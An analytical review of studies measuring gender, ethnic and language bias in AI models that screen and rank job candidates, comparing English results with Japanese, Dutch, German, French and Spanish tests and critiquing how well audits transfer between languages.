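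The first names are another weakness because they come from a study of children born between 2008 and 2022, who are too young to be experienced doctors or finance managers in 2026. Such a name might seem odd to a Japanese recruiter on a senior CV, and it might also affect a model's assessment. Both genders' names have this problem, but it makes the test less like real hiring.

Even so, the direction of the bias matches the English evidence. In Wang and Wu's English tests with JobFair, GPT-4o significantly favoured women in every industry tested. Converting CVs from the same collection into Japanese and adding Japanese names did not reverse its preference. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest alignment training as the cause, but acknowledge that their study design cannot establish this.

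### German and the remaining gaps

The German study by Leininger and colleagues tested how models write CVs, not how they screen them. A German employer cannot audit screening just by changing the names on existing CVs, as Lippens did in Dutch. German job titles often have masculine and feminine forms, so a woman's CV with a man's name on it might still contain the feminine title *Beraterin* (consultant). The auditor would have to change the name and job title together or use neutral wording, and these two methods test slightly different things.

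None of these audits used French, Spanish, Italian, Polish or a Nordic language, so they are even less useful to employers who screen applicants in those languages.

Dutch coverage is also uneven. Samson and colleagues point out that Amsterdam recognises sixteen protected grounds, including religion, pregnancy and social class, whereas the Dutch hiring benchmark tests two. They did measure bias by age and disability, but with multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, such as whether a grandmother or a daughter has trouble remembering things. A model that answers correctly may still score older applicants lower, and the researchers consider it an open question whether good results on such benchmarks lead to fairer decisions in practice.

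### Why one language is not enough to measure the effect of language

A good Dutch audit of the model in use is enough for an employer that screens only in Dutch. The audit doesn't need to establish whether a penalty comes from the language, the names or the vacancies, because all three will be present in actual use. The cause matters for predicting the result in another language.

Rozado found no significant advantage for women when models rated English CVs one at a time. Hoffstedde and colleagues used the same method and scale in Japanese, and found a significant advantage for women in four of five models. This may be because models favour women more in Japanese, but the experiments also used different models, CVs, jobs, names and instructions, and the Japanese one may have been better able to detect a small effect.

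A comparison group within the audit can narrow down the explanations for a penalty. Lippens included White American names, so he could separate a penalty for being Black from a penalty for having an American name. He could not tell whether the American-name penalty would disappear in English without also running the test in English.

Hoffstedde and colleagues could have run that additional test fairly easily, because their CVs were originally in English. They could have scored the originals with the same five models, the same Japanese names in Roman letters and a translated prompt. Any change in women's advantage would then have come from the combined change in language and CV format. To separate the two, they would also have needed the Japanese-style CVs in English.

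## Experiments that run the same test in more than one language

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with UWV, the Dutch employment and social security agency, and gave the same models the same cases and names in English and Dutch. They concluded that the patterns of bias were broadly similar in the two languages, with larger differences between groups in Dutch. Their figures support this for gender and age, but only partly for ethnic background. Very few of their cases concern hiring.

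### The same 70 requests in English and Dutch

The test uses 70 requests of about 120 words each, which earlier researchers wrote with the language model Claude 2. Each request gives arguments for and against something, such as a mortgage, a visa, an organ transplant or a date, and asks for a yes or no. Only two ask whether to make a job offer. Huijzer and Chen replaced American references with neutral ones, such as "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" for "State Department". Claude 3 then translated the requests into Dutch, and a reviewer checked the translations.

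The person in each request had one of six backgrounds (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican), was a man or a woman, and was 25, 45 or 65 years old, which makes 36 combinations. Each combination appeared in five versions, one that stated the background and gender and four that only gave a name suggesting them. With two languages and six sets of instructions, the researchers ran 70 × 36 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 151,200 prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

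The researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes", or "Ja" in Dutch. This can reveal a preference too small to change the answer, so a difference in these probabilities does not necessarily mean that anyone would have received a different decision.

Both models favoured women over men and 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds in both languages, whether the prompt stated the person's background and gender or only gave a name. When the models saw only a name, the preference for women was mostly not statistically significant. An English audit of these models would therefore have predicted the direction of both biases in Dutch. The researchers' table of averages for all 70 requests shows the gender and age differences in the opposite direction, apparently because its rows are in reverse order.

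### Do the groups keep their order?

Background is harder to judge because there are six groups to compare. The table shows GPT-4o's preferences as regression coefficients, with European-Americans as the reference group at zero. A coefficient of 0.407 means the odds of a yes were about 1.5 times those for the reference group (e^0.407 ≈ 1.5), and a negative coefficient means the odds were lower.

| Background | Stated, English | Stated, Dutch | Name only, English | Name only, Dutch |
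|---|---|---|---|---|
| European-American | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| African-American | 0.327 | 0.407 | 0.157 | 0.051 |
| Mexican | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Dutch | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.134 | −0.118 |
| Moroccan | 0.007 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.043 |
| Turkish | −0.029 | 0.075 | 0.069 | −0.027 |

The correlation between an English column and the matching Dutch one measures how well the English result predicts the Dutch one. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and around 0 if the English coefficients are no help in predicting the Dutch ones. To calculate it:

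1. Subtract each column's average from its six coefficients. When the prompt states the background, the averages are 0.063 in English and 0.149 in Dutch, so African-Americans are 0.264 above average in English and 0.258 above in Dutch.
2. Multiply each group's two differences and add up the products.
3. Square the differences and add up the squares for each language separately.
4. Divide the sum of products by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together.

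The next table shows the sums, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

| | Stated, all six groups | Stated, without African-Americans | Name only, all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 82.97 | 1.186 | 5.367 |
| Sum of squares, English | 86.68 | 3.047 | 25.77 |
| Sum of squares, Dutch | 109.6 | 29.63 | 22.81 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because African-Americans contribute 68 of the 83 in the sum of products used to calculate it. GPT-4o strongly favoured them in both languages. Among the other five groups, the English order barely predicted the Dutch one. Moroccans, for instance, were level with European-Americans in English but second only to African-Americans in Dutch.

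When the prompt only gives a name, the correlation is just 0.22, mainly because of the Dutch names. In English, Dutch names raised the odds of a yes by about 14% compared with European-American names. In Dutch, the same names lowered the odds by about 11% and moved from third place to last. Without the Dutch group, the correlation rises to 0.69. When the prompt states the background instead, a different group produces most of the agreement.

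The results for GPT-3.5 fit the researchers' conclusion better than those for the newer model, which was less consistent between the languages. GPT-3.5's correlation between the languages is 0.93 for stated backgrounds and 0.91 for names, though excluding African-Americans lowers these to 0.57 and 0.80.

These correlations are all imprecise. Six groups are very few, and many of the coefficients are not statistically significant, so part of the order is noise. Even if the groups were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.12 would run from about −0.85 to 0.91. The calculation does show that the evidence for a shared order comes mostly from one American minority. That evidence is of limited use to an employer in Rotterdam who wants to know about Turkish and Moroccan applicants, but the calculation doesn't prove that GPT-4o ranks groups differently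 in Dutch.

The paper also contradicts itself about the Dutch group. According to the text, the group is at a significant disadvantage in Dutch prompts generally, but the table has a small positive coefficient for it when the prompt states the background.

### How much larger are the gaps in Dutch?

Across all 70 requests, the gap between GPT-4o's most and least favoured backgrounds was 2.6 percentage points in English and 3.7 in Dutch when the prompt stated the background. The gap was 1.3 points in English and 2.5 in Dutch when the prompt gave only a name. GPT-3.5's gaps were also larger in Dutch. These averages include many requests that the models almost always approved or almost always rejected, where background could hardly make a difference.

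Huijzer and Chen therefore also ran the analysis on only those requests where the average probability of a yes was between 5% and 95%. Each ratio below is the average for the least favoured background divided by the average for the most favoured one.

| Model and signal | Requests, English / Dutch | Largest gap, English | Largest gap, Dutch | Ratio, English | Ratio, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
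| GPT-3.5, stated | 29 / 19 | 9.6 points | 16.3 points | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 24 / 20 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, stated | 18 / 10 | 10.2 points | 19.5 points | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, name only | 18 / 17 | 3.1 points | 9.0 points | 0.95 | 0.87 |

If we treat these probabilities as selection rates, both models pass the four-fifths test in English but fail it in Dutch when the prompt states the background. When the prompt gives only names, they pass in both languages.

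The two languages were not compared on the same requests, so this result can't be taken as clear evidence of a failure to transfer. The researchers filtered each language separately, leaving GPT-4o with 18 requests in English and ten in Dutch. The Dutch requests also had a lower average probability of a yes (47% against 67%), which by itself makes the ratio worse. A fairer comparison would use only requests that were uncertain in both languages. The figures for all 70 requests avoid the mismatch and still show larger gaps in Dutch, but by about one point rather than nine.

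Instructions reduced the differences but did not remove them. The most effective prompt told the model to ignore demographic details, told it to act as an unbiased expert and set out steps for reaching a decision. It reduced the largest difference between groups by about 27% on average. All the instructions helped GPT-4o, at least in English, but not all of them helped GPT-3.5. Since the effect varied with both model and language, a vendor that fixes a problem with an English prompt still needs to test the Dutch version.

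The researchers found much less bias when the models summarised the requests instead of deciding them. They removed the words that revealed the person's group from each summary and had the model decide based on the rest. Background and gender had no significant effect in either language. The only significant age difference was for GPT-3.5 in English, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance.

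### The same model and language with a different task

Lippens also tested GPT-3.5 in Dutch and signalled origin through names, but he had it score CVs for real vacancies. Among Dutch, White American and Black American names, Dutch names scored highest in his audit and Black American names lowest. The order was reversed in Huijzer and Chen's test, where African-American names did best (0.059), followed by European-American (0) and Dutch names (−0.084). In both studies, Turkish names did worse than Dutch ones.

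The differences between names in the second study are small and could be noise. But when the prompt stated the background, GPT-3.5 clearly favoured African-Americans in Dutch, with a coefficient of 0.38. Huijzer and Chen note that this conflicts with Lippens. He also used GPT-3.5, but they describe his model as GPT-4, which makes a difference between models seem like a possible explanation.

The task is a more likely explanation, because most of Huijzer and Chen's requests had nothing to do with a job and asked for a yes or no instead of a score. The names also came from different sources, since Lippens took his from surveys and earlier experiments, whereas Huijzer and Chen had GPT-4o generate theirs. Whatever the cause, the Black-White difference changed sign while the language stayed the same, so an employer can't assume that a test predicts the result of a CV audit just because both are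 in Dutch.

### Comparisons that change more than the language

Other multilingual studies of bias do not concern hiring, and most change something else along with the language. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) measured how often models found a stereotyped sentence more likely than a matching sentence about a more advantaged group. A model with no preference would score 50%. Two English models scored 61% and 65%, two French ones 55% and 58%, and two Dutch ones 55% each. But these were six different models, each tested in its own language, so the English models may have scored higher because of their design or training data rather than the language. Testing one multilingual model in all three languages could have separated these explanations, but the study tested its multilingual model only in Dutch.

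*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested the same six models in English, Spanish, French and German, but used different Reddit posts for each language. The models repeatedly chose which of two groups fitted a sentence, and Sun measured how one-sided the choices were. On average, the choices were most one-sided in Spanish for gender and in German for race and religion. For gender, the difference between Australian and Canadian posts (0.294 against 0.200) was more than twice the difference between German and English ones (0.285 against 0.247), so a single result for English can hide large differences between countries.

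Sun's measure cannot distinguish a model that always chose the stereotype from one that always rejected it, because both would score 1. Many of the results are close to 0.25, which is about what random choices would average. Posts from different places also cover different topics. The study is a reason to test more than one country for each language, but it cannot show which group a hiring model would disadvantage.

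The languages in a model's training data can also affect bias. Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, trained five small models on one language each and a sixth on all five. All six models were nearly the same size and were trained on the same amount of text. The multilingual model was less biased on translated stereotype tests. This is one of the few results that can be attributed to training languages with some confidence, although the models were far smaller than those an employer would use today.

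### How the language of a CV can change its score

All these comparisons concern differences between groups. The language of a text can also raise or lower everyone's score, which a name-swap audit in one language cannot detect. Suppose a Dutch employer accepts CVs in Dutch and English and shortlists every applicant who scores at least 72. The scores in this table are invented.

| Language of the CV | Local name | Foreign name | Gap between names | Shortlisted |
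|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 74 | 1 point | both |
| English | 70 | 69 | 1 point | neither |

An audit in either language would find a gap of one point and no difference in who gets shortlisted. But applicants who write in English lose five points, and many of them will have recently moved to the Netherlands. The employer would reject more foreign applicants even though the model hardly responds to foreign names. The effect of the language an applicant writes in is separate from the effect of the languages they list, which Tan and colleagues isolated by changing only that line of the CV.

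Huijzer and Chen found this kind of difference in GPT-3.5. When the prompt stated the person's background, the average probability of a yes for the same 70 requests was 53% in English and 79% in Dutch. The results were similar when the prompt used names. The difference nearly disappeared with GPT-4o, which averaged 83% in English and 81% in Dutch.

GPT-3.5's largest gap in approval rates between backgrounds grew from 4.4 percentage points in English to 5.6 in Dutch. But it approved more requests in Dutch, so the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest improved slightly, from 0.92 to 0.93.

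The broadest evidence comes from outside hiring. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that score the answers of other models. They used questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages, so the content was the same in all 23. Four models gave marks from 1 to 5, following instructions in the language of the test. The other four were reward models, which developers train to produce a numerical score for an answer.

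Average marks differed by up to about half a point between languages. The prompted models gave some of their highest marks to Hindi and Hebrew and some of their lowest to Italian, French and Spanish. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with the lowest marks going to English. In general, languages with less text on the web received higher marks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply marked down languages they handle badly.

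The researchers suspected that models score more leniently when less certain about the text. Scores did rise with uncertainty, but language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for this, so uncertainty explains only part of the variation between languages.

Developers usually check reward models by measuring how often they rank the better of two answers first. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could rank answers correctly more than 90% of the time and still apply very different standards in different languages. When they used one cut-off for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. For example, one model correctly ranked two answers to a question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cut-off.

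The pattern also appeared in two further models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. In some of these tests, Greek was among the most generously scored languages and French or Italian among the most strictly scored. The same problem could arise with CVs. A vendor might show that its model reliably prefers strong candidates to weak ones in every language without showing that a score of 72 means the same in each.

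We cannot estimate from these results how many points a French CV would lose, because the models were judging chatbot answers and translating the scoring instructions may have contributed to the shift. An employer that writes the instructions in one language but accepts CVs in several could see a different pattern.

Setting a separate cut-off for each language is a possible solution, but it requires software that identifies the language, and mixed texts can confuse that software. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the texts as English. Applying the resulting cut-offs produced an acceptance rate of 75% instead of the intended 50%. Many European CVs also mix languages, such as German documents with English job titles. Separate cut-offs would also hide real differences in qualifications if, say, a vacancy attracted stronger applicants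 in English than in Dutch. Scoring translations of the same CVs would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the model.

### Higher scores for local universities

Language can also change how a model rates particular facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet advise people on universities, travel and relocation in English, Japanese, Chinese, French, German and Korean. In the title's example, GPT-3.5 rated Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese.

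Some of this could be because models give higher scores overall in one language, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each language's average score and still found that models tended to rate places higher in the local language. For universities, the effect was strong in countries with a single main language other than English, and GPT-4 and Claude had much less of a preference for English-speaking countries when answering in English.

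The researchers also compared a country's average score in its own language with its average across all the languages. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning, the own-language score was higher by 0.52 points for China, 0.27 for Germany and 0.26 for France, but the difference was almost zero for the United States and the United Kingdom. Without the reasoning, Germany's advantage fell to 0.03, while China's was 0.54. With Claude, France's advantage was −0.01 with reasoning and 0.19 without it. An audit that skips the reasoning step to save money could therefore miss the effect or find one that the real system doesn't have.

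This was not a hiring experiment, but most graduates list their university on their CV. A hiring system might rate a degree from Munich higher, relative to one from Ankara or Warsaw, when prompted in German than when prompted in English. Employers may have legitimate reasons to prefer one university to another, but the language of the prompt is not a legitimate reason. A name-swap audit would miss this effect because it keeps the university the same. Auditors could test for it by changing the university and the language separately.

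### British and Indian job interviews

*Invisible Filters* by Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) concerns hiring, but it compares two populations speaking English rather than two languages. The researchers had job seekers answer five interview questions on video, and analysed transcripts from 99 people in India and 95 in the UK sample. They replaced names, cities and similar details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on how employable the person seemed, the impression they made, and how well they promoted themselves and told a story.

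Both models gave the Indian transcripts clearly lower scores for everything except self-promotion, where the difference was significant only in GPT-4o's scores. Across the measures, median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. Word choice and sentence structure could have caused the gap, so the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and how confident the wording was. After the adjustment, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for employability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

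The researchers then added names to 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions of India. GPT-4o's scores did not change with caste or region. Scores for women and men differed slightly on two measures, but the differences disappeared in a stricter comparison. A name-swap audit would therefore have found little wrong with the model, even though it gave Indian candidates much lower scores.

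The Indian participants' lower scores were not necessarily unfair. They were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The British participants were also native English speakers. The researchers did not adjust for age or experience, and they had no independent measure of how good the answers were. Speech recognition can also make more mistakes with Indian accents, although most of the errors the researchers found in a manual check involved names, which they had removed.

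The study therefore shows that groups' scores still differ after names are removed, but it doesn't show how much of that difference is bias. A better test would rewrite the same answers in British and Indian English without changing the facts. The same design could test Dutch or German written by native speakers and by fluent immigrants. This matters even to employers who screen in only one language, since their applicants don't all write it the same way.

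### Can the model read the CV?

A model may also treat applicants differently because it understands some languages less well. Carrino, Estrella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JobResQA* with 105 artificial CVs and matching job descriptions. Two linguists wrote 581 questions that a recruiter might ask, from whether the candidate meets the educational requirements to how well their experience fits the role. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate everything from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Chinese, and native speakers checked samples and corrected errors.

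Another run of Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the linguists' answer. The table shows the average scores for five of the nine models.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
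| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

All nine models did best in English, but their weakest languages differed. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly in German and well in Italian, while the earlier Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern. An employer that tested the older version in German and then upgraded could have got a much worse system for German CVs without noticing any change in English.

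Some of these drops may reflect the language a model answered in rather than errors in reading. The scoring instructions required an answer in the language of the question, so a model that understood a German CV but answered in English could lose points. That might explain why two similar models have sudden drops in different languages, but the published averages cannot confirm it. The scores also depend on the judgement of another language model, which may have its own language bias. If it was stricter in English, as many of the models in Zhou and colleagues' study were, the real advantage of English would be larger than the table suggests.

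JobResQA measures accuracy, not discrimination, but a model that can't distinguish qualified from unqualified German applicants may show no gap between names because it scores everyone alike. Auditors can check for this by including a stronger and a weaker version of each CV and testing whether the model scores the stronger one higher in every language.

The benchmark could also help with the missing audits in German, Spanish and Italian. Its CVs have placeholders for names, nationalities and universities, and the translations use forms that include both genders, so an auditor could insert the same applicants into all five versions. Carrino and colleagues warn that these forms are less common in real CVs and that the translations may not read as if native speakers wrote them. They designed the placeholders for bias studies, but their experiments tested only how well the models answered the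 questions.

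## Candidate ranking in five languages

In November 2026, the French freelance platform Malt published *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, a benchmark for ranking candidates in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. It tests eleven embedding models on profiles that differ only in whether their wording is masculine or feminine. In English and Dutch, changing the wording hardly affects a profile's position. In French, it moves profiles by more than 100 places on average with every model.

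### How the benchmark makes and ranks a twin

Malt's researchers derived 134 occupations and their typical skills from about 660,000 real freelancer profiles. A Gemini language model used these to write 4,019 fictitious profiles, 200 detailed project briefs and 200 short search queries. For 669 of the profiles, roughly one per occupation in each language, the researchers added a counterfactual twin, a copy changed only in its masculine or feminine word forms.

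Gemini also wrote the twins, changing pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings in the profile's title, description and work history but keeping the skills and technical content. The test does not use names. In French, *un consultant expérimenté* (an experienced consultant) became *une consultante expérimentée*. In Spanish, *desarrollador* (developer) became *desarrolladora*.

The embedding model scores every profile against a brief. The benchmark then ranks the original and its twin separately against the same competitors, whose text and scores stay unchanged. A version's rank is one plus the number of competitors that score higher. If four competitors outscore the masculine version and eleven outscore the feminine one, they rank 5th and 12th. Unlike the rankings in Yashwant and colleagues' demonstration, this design can detect a penalty that applies equally to all women.

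### Three measures of a change in rank

The ranks below are invented. Each row compares the two versions of one profile for one brief.

| Comparison | Masculine rank | Feminine rank | Masculine minus feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| C | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| D | 40 | 38 | +2 |
| E | 300 | 390 | −90 |

The top-ten overlap is the number of comparisons in which both versions reach the top ten, divided by the number in which at least one does. Both versions reach it in A and B, and only the masculine one does in C, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. An overlap of 1 means that changing the wording never moved a candidate into or out of the top ten.

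The mean rank shift is the average number of places between the two versions, regardless of direction. Here it is (0 + 3 + 5 + 2 + 90) / 5 = 20. Comparison E accounts for 18 of those 20 places, although a recruiter would probably never see either version in that comparison.

The rank-biserial correlation, or direction score, measures whether the changes favour one gender. To calculate it:

1. Leave out comparisons with no change, in this case A.
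2. Number the others from the smallest change to the largest, which gives D = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and E = 4.
3. Add up the numbers where the feminine version ranked better (1) and where the masculine version did (2 + 3 + 4 = 9).
4. Divide the difference by the total: (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8.

A score of −1 means that every change favoured the masculine version, and +1 that every change favoured the feminine one. The score depends on the order of the changes but not on their size. If the feminine version in E had ranked 306th instead of 390th, the mean shift would fall from 20 to 3.2, but the direction score would still be −0.8.

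### Stable in two languages, unstable in three

On the project briefs, all eleven models had a top-ten overlap of 1.00 in both English and Dutch. The mean shift was below half a place in English and 0.00 in Dutch. The table shows the other languages for eight of the models, with English shifts for comparison. It leaves out three Arctic Embed models designed mainly for English.

| Model | Overlap, French | Overlap, Spanish | Overlap, German | Mean shift, English | Mean shift, French |
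|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (small) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 310 |
| E5 (base) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 525 |
| E5 (large) | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 431 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 198 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 152 |
| PPLX Embed | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 122 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 114 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 106 |

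E5 (base) falls from a perfect overlap in English to 0.20 in French. Of the French profiles that reached the top ten in at least one version, four out of five did so in only one. The direction score was −0.99, so the version that missed the top ten was presumably almost always the feminine one.

English results don't show which models are likely to be unstable in French. Every model has the same overlap in English, so overlap can't be used to rank them. Their mean shifts do differ, but Qwen3 Embedding had the largest shift of the eleven models in English and the smallest in French.

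A model can also be unstable without favouring either gender. Arctic Embed (v2, large) matched profiles to briefs more accurately than any other model, and its direction scores were close to zero in all three gendered languages. But its Spanish overlap was only 0.53, so word endings often determined whether a candidate reached the top ten.

The exact overlap figures are less certain than the broad pattern. French profiles with twins make up about 3% of all profiles, so an even spread would give them only about 67 of the 2,000 top-ten places across the 200 briefs. The researchers' confidence intervals account for the choice of briefs but not of profiles. Small samples might also help explain why Arctic Embed (small), one of the English-focused models, had a perfect overlap in Spanish despite a mean shift of 100 places. The researchers suggest that English-focused models may be stable partly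 because they are less sensitive to the grammar.

### Does the English direction predict the French one?

The next table gives the direction scores for the same eight models. Negative scores favour masculine wording.

| Model | English, briefs | English, short queries | French, briefs | Spanish, briefs | German, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (small) | +0.83 | −0.88 | −0.93 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
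| E5 (base) | −0.99 | −0.15 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| E5 (large) | −0.78 | −0.32 | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.87 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | −0.32 | −0.04 | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| BGE-m3 | −0.99 | +0.04 | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| PPLX Embed | −0.27 | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | −0.27 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | +0.98 | +0.99 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.46 |

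On briefs, all eight models have negative (masculine) French scores. The English and French signs agree for six models and differ for E5 (small) and Qwen3 Embedding. The English signs therefore predict the French ones less accurately than guessing "masculine" every time, which would be right for all eight.

The extreme English scores are also less important than they look. If 990 of 1,000 profiles kept their rank and the other ten each lost one place when the wording was feminine, the direction score would be −1. But the mean shift would be only 0.01 places, and applicants would be unlikely to notice. Qwen3's score of +0.98 similarly corresponds to an average movement of less than half a place.

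Four of the eight models reverse direction between long briefs and short queries in English, while only Qwen3 does so in French. E5 (small) goes from strongly favouring feminine wording to strongly favouring masculine wording, although the shifts are less than a quarter of a place in both cases. These reversals count against treating a consistent direction as a faint sign of a bias that stronger wording would bring out, because such a bias should at least be stable within English.

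French is a much better guide to the other gendered languages. Across the eight models, the French direction scores on briefs correlate at 0.99 with the Spanish scores and 0.92 with the German, but only 0.19 with the English. Three of the models belong to the E5 family, so they are not really independent, but without them the French correlations are still 0.99 with Spanish and 0.79 with German. An employer that has tested one of these models in French therefore has some idea of what to expect in Spanish or German, at least for this kind of test.

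The masculine advantage may come partly from how models combine languages. Malt's researchers point to earlier work showing that feminine job titles lie further from their English translations than masculine ones do in the models' embeddings (numerical representations of text). *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) found that the bias in older word embeddings changed with the language used as the common reference. Neither finding shows what caused the bias in these eleven models.

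### A fair model or a weak test?

The English and French tests use the same procedure, but the English test signals gender more weakly. French marks gender on many nouns, adjectives and participles, so changing a freelancer's gender requires extensive rewriting. English marks it mainly in pronouns such as "he" and "she", which freelancers seldom need when describing themselves in the first person. Many English twins are therefore almost identical to their originals, and a model that discriminated heavily against women could still pass the English test.

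The Dutch result may be even less informative. Dutch has some feminine job titles, but Malt's researchers suggest that professionals increasingly use neutral ones, which would leave little to change. They did not measure how much the twins differed in each language. If the Dutch twins are identical to their originals, the mean shift must be zero.

Embedding models can encode gender from English text when the text contains clues to it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained classifiers to infer gender from CV data that included short biographies, which nine embedding models had converted into numbers. Accuracy was 97% to 99.5% when the biographies contained names, pronouns and titles, and 75% to 80% after these were removed. However, a model that encodes gender won't necessarily rank men and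 women differently.

A fairer comparison would give the English profiles a stronger signal, such as a name. TalentCLEF, a competition for job-matching software, did this in 2026. Its test used 476 English CVs and their Spanish equivalents, and the gendered versions differed in names as well as job titles (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, 2026). The organisers generated the CVs in English and used language models to translate them into Spanish, with human checks (TalentCLEF, *Description of the Corpus*).

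The competition used rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two rankings are, with more weight on the top places, and equals 1 if they are identical. The eleven teams averaged 0.897 in English and 0.892 in Spanish, and their scores in the two languages had a correlation of 0.97. Once the English CVs carried a real signal of gender, the English rankings were no longer perfectly stable, and their stability predicted stability in Spanish very well.

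This supports the view that Malt's English test was too weak but does not prove it, because the competition's systems were more elaborate than single embedding models and rank-biased overlap does not show which gender benefited. One team, DevoMatcher, masked demographic details and had the largest drop from English to Spanish (0.949 to 0.911). That could be because masking removed most of the signal in English but left gendered job titles in Spanish, although the overview does not say what the team masked.

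Rankings were least stable when the vacancy was in English and the CVs were in Spanish, with an average of 0.852. International companies that advertise in English and accept CVs in the local language would therefore overestimate their system's stability if they tested each language separately.

Conversely, the large French shifts may partly reflect the number of words rewritten, which could move a profile even if the changes had nothing to do with gender. Malt could check this with a control twin that replaced as many words with neutral synonyms. If the control also moved by 100 places, much of the mean shift would reflect general sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity would be a weaker explanation for E5's direction scores, because neutral changes should not consistently favour masculine forms. They might seem to, however, if most originals were masculine and rewriting tended to make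 a profile a slightly worse match.

### Masculine and feminine job titles in other tests

Rankings also change with grammatical gender when the text being matched is only a job title. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) searched lists of job titles with masculine and feminine versions of the same query in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. None of the five embedding models they tested returned identical rankings for the two versions. The similarity between rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 on a version of rank-biased overlap, on which two unrelated orderings of a long list would score about 0.5.

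Their worst Spanish case was the word for lawyer. With *abogado* (masculine), two of the top 20 results from E5 (base) were associate or assistant positions, compared with eight for *abogada* (feminine), including a legal internship. The researchers picked this extreme example because it had the lowest similarity, but it shows how a difference in rankings can steer women towards junior jobs.

One possible cause is word matching. The job lists in that example were masculine, so a masculine query resembled them more. If this were the only cause, feminine queries should work better than masculine ones on feminine lists. In Spanish they did for four of the five models, but masculine queries still found relevant jobs more accurately for all five models in French and for four in German. An employer therefore can't assume that adding feminine job titles to its advertisements will remove the disadvantage.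 The French and German results are less reliable, however, because only the Spanish translations were checked manually.

In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter had models suggest official occupation codes for German job titles. Pairs such as *Autor* and *Autorin* (author) got different top-five suggestions in 54% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The GPT model included the correct code most often but was biased towards feminine titles. The masculine advantage in Malt's results may therefore not apply to other types of model or other tasks.

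In the previous year's competition, which tested Spanish and German job titles, one team removed grammatical gender by translating everything into English. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) reports that this team's rankings were perfectly stable but the least accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.171, compared with 0.521 for the best team. Translation was probably not the main reason for the low accuracy, because the system scored only 0.199 on titles that were already in English. Another team, which used a classification system, also had perfectly stable rankings and scored 0.469, so stable rankings can be fairly accurate.

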